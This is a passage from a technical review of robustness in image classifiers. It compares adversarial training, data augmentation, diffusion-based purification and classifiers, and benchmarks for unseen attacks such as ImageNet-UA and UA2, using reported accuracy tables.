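The filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training, which supports the hypothesis. A more direct test added a single wave pattern of L2 norm 4 to each image and repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When the test images instead had random noise of norm 8 confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's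 error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the metric. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but mean corruption error, another common metric, worsened from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides the network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error, here that of the ordinary network, and averages the ratios. The increase in error on fog, from 10.0% to 27.4% (a ratio of 2.7), therefore outweighs the larger absolute decrease on glass blur, from 43.2% to 19.8% (a ratio of 0.46).

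The frequency account does not predict everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a photograph's content, but needs the low ones. Unlike the noise, fog also lowers the contrast of whatever lies behind it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

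### Training at a much smaller radius

Earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published networks without adjusting the training radius, which had been chosen to resist attacks. They instead trained ResNet-18s at many radii. These are the CIFAR-10-C accuracies, in per cent, for L2 training.

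| Corruption | No attack | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| **Average, 15 corruptions** | 74.6 | 81.9 | **83.4** | 79.4 | 73.7 |

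The best L2 radius is 0.1, a fifth of the usual size. Clean accuracy there is 93.6%, against 95.1% for ordinary training, and the adversarially trained network has higher overall accuracy once about 15% of images are corrupted. L∞ training also works better at a small radius. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255, which is slightly below ordinary training. Small radii keep most of the gain on noise and blur while limiting the losses elsewhere, but they don't remove the trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe. Accuracy on fog and contrast already drops at a radius of 0.01.

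A linear classifier shows how training against changes of length 0.1 can help with noise of length 5. Only the part of a change that points straight at the decision boundary can alter the classifier's answer. An attacker puts the whole change in that direction, while random noise spreads its length over all 3,072 colour values. The most severe Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, so its typical component in any one direction is 5.34/√3,072, or about 0.1. If no change of length 0.1 can alter the classifier's answer, this noise will leave the answer unchanged at least 84% of the time. Kireev and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ford and colleagues (2019), who linked errors under Gaussian noise to the existence of small adversarial changes. The argument doesn't cover fog, because fog changes neighbouring pixels together.

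*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* also tests relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which is similar to perceptual adversarial training (PAT) but takes less compute. PAT has to find an altered image whose activations stay close to the original's. RLAT instead perturbs the activations directly, without requiring that any image produce them.

1. Run the network on an unaltered image.
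2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and to the activations at several layers.
3. Add a change directly to each of these, in the direction of its gradient and with a fixed L2 length for each layer.
4. Update the weights using the loss from this altered run.

Because it needs only one gradient step, training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 for the fast version of PAT and 1.3 for L2 training. RLAT reached 84.1% on corrupted images. That is only 0.7 points above L2 training, though the standard deviation over three RLAT runs was 0.2 points, so the difference is probably real. PAT, with its limit also tuned for corruptions, scored 82.4% by its results at the five severities. (The main comparison in the paper gives 80.6%, which those results don't support.)

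### Compared with data augmentation

Data augmentation is the main alternative to adversarial training for handling image corruptions, and it often does better. AugMix, for example, trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of each image. A version with a consistency penalty also trains the network to give similar predictions for the different copies. The next table gives percentage accuracies from Kireev and colleagues, with radii tuned for corruptions. "IN-100" is ImageNet-100.

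| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | IN-100 clean | IN-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| The same with RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

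On CIFAR-10-C, small-radius adversarial training gains well over half as much as AugMix. On the larger images, it gains at most 1.3 points, while AugMix gains almost 12. Adding RLAT to AugMix helps by one to two points on both datasets, so the two methods aren't simply substitutes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training, because augmentations can resemble the test corruptions. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, and some AugMix operations look like JPEG damage. Adversarial training uses knowledge of the corruptions only to choose the radius. Kireev and colleagues chose it using the test corruptions, but they got the same scores when they chose it using four other corruptions.

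Training with random noise can also make a network overfit to one noise strength. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was added to every CIFAR-10 training image, the network's loss was lowest at about that noise level and higher on cleaner images. Gaussian noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same L2 length, here about 2.8, so the network almost never trains on smaller changes. Leaving half the images clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. L2 adversarial training didn't overfit in this way.

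Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, beat adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. It averaged 86.1% accuracy, with 94.6% on fog, even after they removed its brightness and contrast operations. Its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy. Training on varied images seems to avoid the bias towards low frequencies that comes with adversarial training, although AutoAugment slightly reduced accuracy on pixelated images.

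### Trends across many networks

Comparisons of many networks must separate robustness from general quality. For many shifts in the kind of photograph, such as a newly collected test set, accuracy on the new images rises with clean accuracy along a nearly straight line once both are on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy left over after subtracting what this line predicts. As *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) defines it,

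effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(clean accuracy),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary networks. By this measure, the L2-trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison does well. Its clean accuracy is lower than the ordinary network's, so a rising line through the ordinary network would predict less than 71.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and it scores 79.2%. The E-AT network would also get credit, even though it is less accurate than the ordinary network on both clean and corrupted images. Effective robustness is useful for studying training methods but can mislead someone choosing a network to deploy.

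The line is less reliable for corruptions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy under the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C departs from it. When the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that its colour values varied together as the images' do, the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy was substantially stronger. This fits the frequency account, since noise that varies like a photograph is concentrated in low frequencies, where adversarial training gives no advantage.

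Croce and colleagues examined the networks on RobustBench under three shifts: CIFAR-10-C; CIFAR-10.1, a resampled test set; and CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three, and L2-trained networks improved most clearly on CIFAR-10-C. Networks that resisted attacks better on CIFAR-10 also tended to resist the same attacks better on the shifted images.

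These correlations don't show that robustness causes the improvement, because, as Croce and colleagues note, higher robust accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which doesn't study adversarial training, shows how much clean accuracy can matter. In one family of vision transformers, larger networks were more accurate under gradually strengthening image changes. After the analysis removed the effect of clean accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy under those changes was −0.36, so the better results came from higher clean accuracy, not from size itself. The same adjustment would make the RobustBench correlations easier to interpret.

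Gains on corruptions also carry over weakly to other kinds of shift. Kireev and colleagues compared RLAT with ordinary training by testing their ImageNet-100 networks on three more image sets. RLAT scored 6.3% against 5.9% on photographs selected because they fool classifiers, 33.1% against 33.2% on paintings and other renditions of the same objects, and 17.7% against 16.6% on images with artificially altered textures.

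## Diffusion-based defences compared on unseen attacks

Adversarial training always leaves some attacks outside its perturbation set, whereas diffusion-based defences don't choose a set. They rely on a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from ordinary images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Because this training involves no attack, proponents argue that the defences should work about equally well against all attacks. A defender can use the model to clean an input before an ordinary classifier labels it, which researchers call purification, or use the model itself as the classifier.

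### Purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier. DiffPure works with any existing classifier and processes each input x in three steps.

1. Add random noise, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where n is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
2. Remove the noise gradually with the diffusion model, which adds a little fresh randomness at each step.
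3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10 the noise level is usually set at step 100 out of 1,000, where α is about 0.9. The noise added to each colour value is then more than five times as large as the biggest change an L∞ attacker can make at 8/255. This noise masks the attack, and the diffusion model fills in the lost detail using what it learned from ordinary images.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. More noise also destroys more of the image, so the defender has to balance the two effects, and the best noise level depends on the attack. In their tests, the best level was 75 steps for L∞ attacks, 100 for L2 and 150 for the flow attack StAdv. Like PAT's LPIPS limit, the noise level is therefore hard to set without knowing the attack. Blau and colleagues proposed a similar purifier in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial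 Defense Using Diffusion Models* (2022).

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with the CIFAR-10 networks from Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT paper. All use a ResNet-50 classifier, and accuracies are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 training | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv training | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
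| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure did at least as well as each model trained against a single attack, even on the attack that model was trained for. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 random test images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. They used AutoAttack for the two norms and took the other defences' results from the earlier paper. They left out ReColorAdv, the fourth attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' test, and concede that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes.

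### Why the first attacks failed

DiffPure's 21-point lead over L∞ training under L∞ attacks is a good reason to check how it was attacked. A proper attack needs the gradient of the whole defence, including about 100 runs of the denoising network. The ordinary way to compute this gradient stores the activations from every run, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that in practice the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

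Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) saves computation by running the purifier normally but computing the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA works well against blurring or JPEG compression, which barely alter an image, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images.

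Randomness is a further problem for the attacker, who has to average over several draws of the noise, as with SNAP. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives randomness, memory cost, and vanishing or exploding gradients as reasons that AutoAttack fails against these defences.

Lee and Kim approximated the purifier with a surrogate that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could compute its gradient directly. They attacked DiffPure paired with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, using L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, again on 512 images.

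| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5 |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack with surrogate gradients | 63.6 |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 46.8 |

The defence is the same in every row, so the 35-point range comes from the attacks. Guided purification, which steers the cleaned image back towards the input, fell further, from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. Without the guidance it scored 38.4%, so staying close to the input probably preserves some of the adversarial perturbation.

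### Revised figures

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computes exact gradients by storing only some of the activations and recalculating the rest. Its PGD attack takes 200 steps and averages over 20 random draws at each. With 100 denoising steps per draw, the attack runs the denoiser 400,000 times for each test image, which is why these papers test so few images.

With a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, DiffPure's L∞ accuracy fell from the originally reported 71.3% to 45.8%. Doubling the number of steps or draws didn't lower it further. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) got 44.5% with a similar attack. They also got 12.9% under StAdv, compared with the originally reported 55.0%, although the two StAdv results used different classifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise found, using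 exact gradients, that DiffPure and guided purification were weaker than their developers had claimed.

Li and colleagues then compared purifiers with adversarially trained networks of the same design. The first row shows a network trained on L∞ attacks with about 50 million extra images generated by a diffusion model. ADBM, their version of DiffPure, uses a purifier also trained on L∞ attacks.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 | Average |
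|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 36.1 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.5 |

Under the stronger attack, DiffPure keeps its advantage on the norms that L∞ training leaves out but loses its lead on L∞, where L∞ training is now 28 points ahead. The purifiers' figures could still fall, because they come from a single type of attack, while the adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers for AI agents that act on images, treats its own results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, even though its attack passes gradients through the denoiser and draws fresh noise at every step.

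### Diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues suspected that purification fails because some of the perturbation survives and still fools the ordinary classifier. They removed that classifier and used a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. The model should predict the noise in a picture of a cat more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "truck".

1. Move the input towards images that the diffusion model considers more probable, in five small steps that change no colour value by more than 8/255. Chen and colleagues call this likelihood maximisation.
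2. Add noise to the result at many different levels.
3. For each class y, predict the noise using that label, and let e_y be the average squared error over all the levels.
4. Give class y the probability exp(−e_y) / Σₖ exp(−e_k), which follows from Bayes' rule if all classes are equally common and the error is a good stand-in for the log-likelihood.

If the error is 3 for "cat" and 5 for "truck", "cat" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

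An ideal diffusion classifier kept 100% accuracy under attack in tests. But "ideal" here means having the lowest possible loss on the test images as well as the training images, so it in effect compares each input with stored, labelled copies of the test images. The real classifier, without step 1, scored 35.9% under L∞ attacks.

The next table gives their main results, in per cent, on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks are AutoAttack for the two norms and a 100-step StAdv. For DiffPure, PGD with exact gradients replaces AutoAttack.

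| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| L2 training | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 | 47.72 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 75.59 | 47.07 | 64.06 | 39.65 | 50.26 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 | 43.35 |
| Diffusion classifier, without step 1 | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 | 68.81 |
| Robust diffusion classifier, all steps | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |

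The full method beats the L∞-trained network by 12.3 points under L2 attacks and the L2-trained network by 22.35 points under L∞ attacks, and it scores 89.45% under StAdv. DiffPure has the lowest average in the table, behind PAT and both specialists. Its lead in Li and colleagues' test came from L1 attacks and a larger L2 radius, so whether it beats adversarial training depends on the attacks used.

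The StAdv results are suspicious. The classifier without step 1 has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, and the full method's accuracy drops by 0.4 points, or about two images out of 512. Yet an L∞ attack on the classifier without step 1 succeeds on most images. Diffusion classifiers may be insensitive to small warps, but a StAdv attack that can't use their gradients properly would give the same numbers. Another attack, meant to match an image's class scores to those of an image from another class, failed in a similar way, with accuracy at 90.04%, slightly above clean accuracy.

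The norm-bounded results have better support. Chen and colleagues used BPDA for step 1 because exact gradients through it require second derivatives and a lot of memory. They checked BPDA against exact gradients in a version with one likelihood step instead of five, where accuracy was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with BPDA. Repeated gradient computations also gave nearly the same direction, unlike with DiffPure. But 69.5% is slightly below the L∞-trained network's 70.9%, and nobody ran the exact attack on the five-step version that scored 75.7%.

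Chen and colleagues also used knowledge of the attack in the design, choosing the 8/255 limit in step 1 by testing several limits on 100 test images against an L∞ attack of radius 8/255. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, the method beat the best L∞-trained network by only 1.8 points on 256 images, well within the sampling error.

### Adversarially training the purifier

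Training the purifier on attacks might make it more robust to those attacks but less robust to others, as happens when a classifier trains on one norm. ADBM is the most direct test of this. During its training, Li and colleagues add an L∞ perturbation to each image before adding the noise, and the diffusion model learns to remove both. They compute the perturbation using gradients from a fixed classifier.

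Compared with DiffPure, ADBM gained 5.5 points under L∞, 5.3 under L1 and 2.5 under L2. The standard deviations are about two points, so the L2 gain could be due to chance, but there is no sign that L∞ training made the purifier worse on the other norms. The random noise may explain this, since it hides much of the difference between kinds of perturbation.

In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the purifier instead of a diffusion model, because their purifier has to run many times during training. Processing 1,000 images took 62 seconds with the GAN, which produces an image in one pass, and 144 minutes with a diffusion model. They add noise to the input, blank out random patches, and let the GAN fill in the picture. They then fine-tune the GAN on attacked images so that a fixed classifier labels its output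 correctly.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, AToP scored 71.2% under L∞, 73.4% under L2 at radius 1 and 56.4% under StAdv. Lin and colleagues report that it beat DiffPure on all three attacks, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but these leads are about the size of the sampling error. The comparison also uses DiffPure's original scores, which fell sharply under later attacks.

Their comparison with the same GAN before fine-tuning is more useful. Under a 20-step L2 attack that averages over random draws, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8%, which suggests that the hybrid keeps its advantage on a norm it was not trained on. The absolute figures are doubtful, though, because the defence shows a symptom of gradient masking. On ImageNette, it scored higher under a 1,000-step attack (82.0%) than under a one-step attack (75.2%).

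A defender can also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues found that this helped when they attacked the defence using adjoint gradients. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, an L∞-trained classifier was 69.0% accurate alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps and 53.0% with 200. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier had learned to resist attacks on natural images, and purified images differ from those.

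### Inference cost and the case for adversarial training

Adversarial training adds computation only during training, so the resulting network classifies images as fast as a normally trained one of the same size. On one GPU, Chen and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image with an adversarially trained network, 0.60 with DiffPure and 1.43 with the fastest version of the robust diffusion classifier. A million images would therefore take under three hours, about a week and more than two weeks, respectively. Lee and Kim's strongest purifier needs 4,700 denoiser evaluations per image because it noises and denoises the image eight times in each run and combines ten runs.

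Much of this computation may be avoidable. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure averaged 49.3% over the three norms with one denoising step and 49.1% with five, while ADBM averaged 52.8% with one and 53.5% with five. Even with one step, the defender still has to run a large denoising network as well as the classifier.

Purification looks better when the attacker can't compute gradients through it. On SVHN, Li and colleagues tested defences against three L∞ attacks that only query the defended model and one that reuses adversarial examples made against an undefended network. ADBM averaged 93.2% accuracy over the four attacks, nearly its clean accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network averaged 81.4%. Purification's random outputs also make query attacks harder, so an attacker who averages the outputs of repeated queries might do more damage.

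Against an attacker with full access, adversarial training is stronger than the comparison with L∞ training suggests, because Li and colleagues did not include a network trained on several norms. Croce and Hein's WideResNet-70-16, fine-tuned with E-AT for three epochs, scored 54.3% under L∞ and 58.3% under L1 at the same radii, compared with ADBM's 47.7% and 49.6%. Its training included L1 attacks, so this shows only that a defender who can predict the likely norms does better by training on them, which also takes far less compute at inference. The case for diffusion is strongest for attacks that nobody has anticipated. The main test of this here is StAdv, under which DiffPure scored 12.9% and another classifier scored 89.45%, though the attack may have failed to test that classifier.

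## Benchmarks that hold attacks out of training

Whether DiffPure beats L∞ training on average depends on which attacks the researchers choose. A benchmark fixes the attacks, their sizes and the scoring rule for all developers, and forbids training on the test attacks.

The benchmark's designers must choose the held-out attacks and their sizes. If the attacks are close relatives of the usual training attacks, a high score shows little about robustness to a truly new attack. If the perturbations are too small, every network passes, and if they are too large, even a person can't tell what the image shows. Accuracies under different attacks are also hard to compare, since 40% may be near the best achievable against one attack and poor against another.

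### A score relative to specially trained models

ImageNet-UA ("unforeseen adversaries") was developed from the 2019 grid of 87 attacks. An early version left L∞ and L2 attacks for training and held out six types: L1 changes, elastic warps, changes to the JPEG-compressed image, fog, snow and striped (Gabor) noise. It included each held-out type at the grid's six calibrated sizes.

The early version corrected for difficulty by comparing each network with specialists, networks trained on the test attack itself. For an attack type A with sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) of a network is

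UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ].

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA ("adversarial training accuracy") is the best accuracy that training on A achieved at that size. A network that matches ATA at every size scores 100. The overall score is the mean UAR over the six attack types.

The next table gives a worked example with two types. The specialists' accuracies are the real calibration values for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but the defence is invented. All figures are percentages.

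| Attack size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, specialists | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| JPEG, invented defence | 75 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 178 |
| Fog, specialists | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Fog, invented defence | 75 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 225 |

The defence's UAR is 50 against both JPEG (178/356.2) and fog (225/449.6), so it reaches half of the achievable accuracy in each case. Its mean accuracy is higher against fog (37.5%) than against JPEG (29.7%) because the fog attack is easier to train against at the largest sizes.

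UAR sums the accuracies across distortion sizes before dividing, which keeps the hardest sizes from distorting the score. At size six, networks trained against the JPEG attack score only 1.1%. A network that scored 2.2% by luck would have a ratio of 200% at that size, but its UAR would rise by only about half a point.

On this score, L2 training raised a ResNet-50 from 14.0 to 50.7. Joint training on L∞ and L2 reached only 50.9 and took twice the compute. Increasing the L∞ training radius improved the L∞ score at every step up to large radii, but the mean over the six held-out types began to fall once the radius reached about 8/255, a decline that measuring only L∞ robustness would have missed.

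### The enlarged attack set

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark in a new version of the 2019 paper, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Every attack is a differentiable function A that turns an image x and a list of adjustable numbers δ into an altered image A(x, δ). The attacker runs PGD on δ, and an L∞ or L2 limit on δ sets the size of the attack. In the "wood" attack, for example, A draws concentric rings using sin √(u² + v²), where u and v are pixel coordinates, and δ distorts these coordinates.

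Eight core attacks determine the score. The other 11, which include fog, blur, whirlpools and grey "prison bars", are for tuning a defence or testing it more fully. The table covers the core attacks at the middle of three sizes. It gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 when the numbers in δ are random and after the attacker has optimised them, along with human accuracy. The network scores about 76% on clean images and people score 95.4%.

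| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Random | Optimised | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | The values that a JPEG file stores for each patch | 74.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| Elastic | A smooth displacement of the pixels | 62.8 | 4.4 | 92.0 |
| Wood | Rings laid over the picture | 55.7 | 6.3 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels within horizontal bars | 55.8 | 0.4 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours and edges of polygons drawn on the picture | 6.3 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
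| Pixel | How strongly each block blurs into one colour | 74.1 | 0.3 | 92.6 |
| Snow | The intensity of individual snowflakes | 74.8 | 0.1 | 90.0 |
| Gabor | Patches of striped noise | 47.7 | 0.9 | 93.4 |

Most of these attacks have little effect until the attacker optimises them. Random snow barely lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy, while optimised snow makes it misclassify nearly every image. In one test, 1,000 random tries per image left the average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search cut it to 7.2%. For rotations, random search worked better than gradient search, because a rotation has only three parameters and these attacks have many more.

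Kaleidoscope is the exception, because randomly coloured polygons already reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%. The test therefore mostly measures whether a network can recognise a partly covered object, and is closer to a common corruption than to an attack.

The last column comes from a study that checked whether the attacks change what a picture shows. Four people each chose a label for every image from a list or marked it as too corrupted, and the study used the majority answer. Glitch did worst on this check, with 16% of its images marked as too corrupted or ambiguous, so even a perfect network might score only about 80% on Glitch images. That limit matters little while the best networks score below 25%. Choosing from a list is easier than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the gap between people and networks is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

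The new score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is the plain mean of the accuracies under the eight attacks and no longer divides by the specialists' accuracy. Adding a new attack takes much less compute because nobody has to train specialists at several sizes, but the score again depends on the difficulty of the attacks as well as the network's weakness.

### Which networks score best

The next table shows results, in percent, for a selection of networks on the full ImageNet. The last two columns are calculated from the individual results. The L∞ column uses ordinary PGD at a radius of 4/255.

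| Network | Clean | L∞ | UA2 | UA2 without Kaleidoscope | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large vision transformer | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 14.2 |
| Vision transformer, L∞-trained | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 28.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
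| ResNet-50, L2-trained, radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained, radius 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The top network, DINOv2, was pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images and had no adversarial training. Its lead depends on the Kaleidoscope attack, where it scores 46.2% and the L∞-trained transformer scores 8.1%. With Kaleidoscope excluded, the L∞-trained transformer leads by three points.

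DINOv2's other scores are also doubtful. Its accuracy under L∞ PGD barely falls as the radius grows, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which is a common symptom of gradient masking. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested it with the two improved PGD attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three radii they tried. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of an L∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The eight core attacks all use the ordinary PGD that failed on DINOv2, so its 27.7% score could be much too high.

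Attack settings can matter a lot even for a network without this problem. In the same paper's separate experiment on whether attacks transfer between networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 attacked directly has a UA2 of 13.2% instead of 1.6%, and 30.4% under Gabor noise instead of 0.9%. The two experiments probably used different attack settings, and the difference in results is as large as the gap between many of the defences in the table.

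L∞ robustness is correlated with UA2 among adversarially trained networks, but it predicts UA2 only loosely. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no L∞ robustness and nearly twice the UA2 of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, so architecture, size and pretraining matter at least as much. Without adversarial training, UA2 also rises with network size, from 9.8% for a ConvNeXt-V2 with 28.6 million weights to 14.9% with 89 million and 19.1% with 198 million.

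Kaufmann and colleagues see this as good news, because ordinary progress in computer vision has brought some robustness with it. But it also makes the score harder to use as a measure of defences. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn that a safety benchmark can end up measuring general ability. Across a group of image classifiers, ordinary ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and −41.8% with accuracy under L∞ PGD. ImageNet-UA seems to lie in between, so comparisons of defences on it should keep the architecture and pretraining data fixed.

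For a fixed architecture, Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L∞ training, because the L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 13.9% and the L∞-trained one 10.0%. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the two score 39.7% and 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. On a similar CIFAR-10 benchmark, L2 training scored 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%, but with 50 million generated training images and smaller radii the two scored about the same, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

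### Methods designed for unseen attacks

The 2023 paper also tests several methods from earlier sections. It tests PAT and variation regularization on ImageNet-100 against the eight attacks at the same sizes.

| Training (ResNet-50, ImageNet-100) | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2, radius 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4 | 29.5 |

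PAT beats L2 training by 1.2 points and has better clean accuracy. (The paper's main text reports a gain of 3.6 points because it gives 22.6% for the best norm-trained network, but the full results don't support that figure.) Adding variation regularization gains 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Both gains are much smaller than those in the methods' own papers, where warps and colour changes made up more of the test.

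Madaan and colleagues' meta noise generator learns to produce training noise for the union of three norms. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it scored 51.1%. The paper's main text compares this with 21.4% for "the best" norm-trained baseline, but the appendix lists an L∞-trained network at 39.8%, and the L2-trained network above reached 45.8%. The real gain is probably five to 11 points, and L2 training on generated images matches it.

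The improvement that needed the least extra computation combined L∞ training with PixMix, an augmentation that blends training images with complex patterns such as fractals. At a training radius of 4/255, adding PixMix raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone scored 15.0% (on a smaller network), so neither method explains the result by itself. However, the patterns may resemble the wood and kaleidoscope attacks, and the benchmark's rules don't cover augmentations that happen to resemble a test attack.

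### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues' MultiRobustBench covers CIFAR-10 and varies the size of each attack much more. It describes robustness to several attacks as a three-step game.

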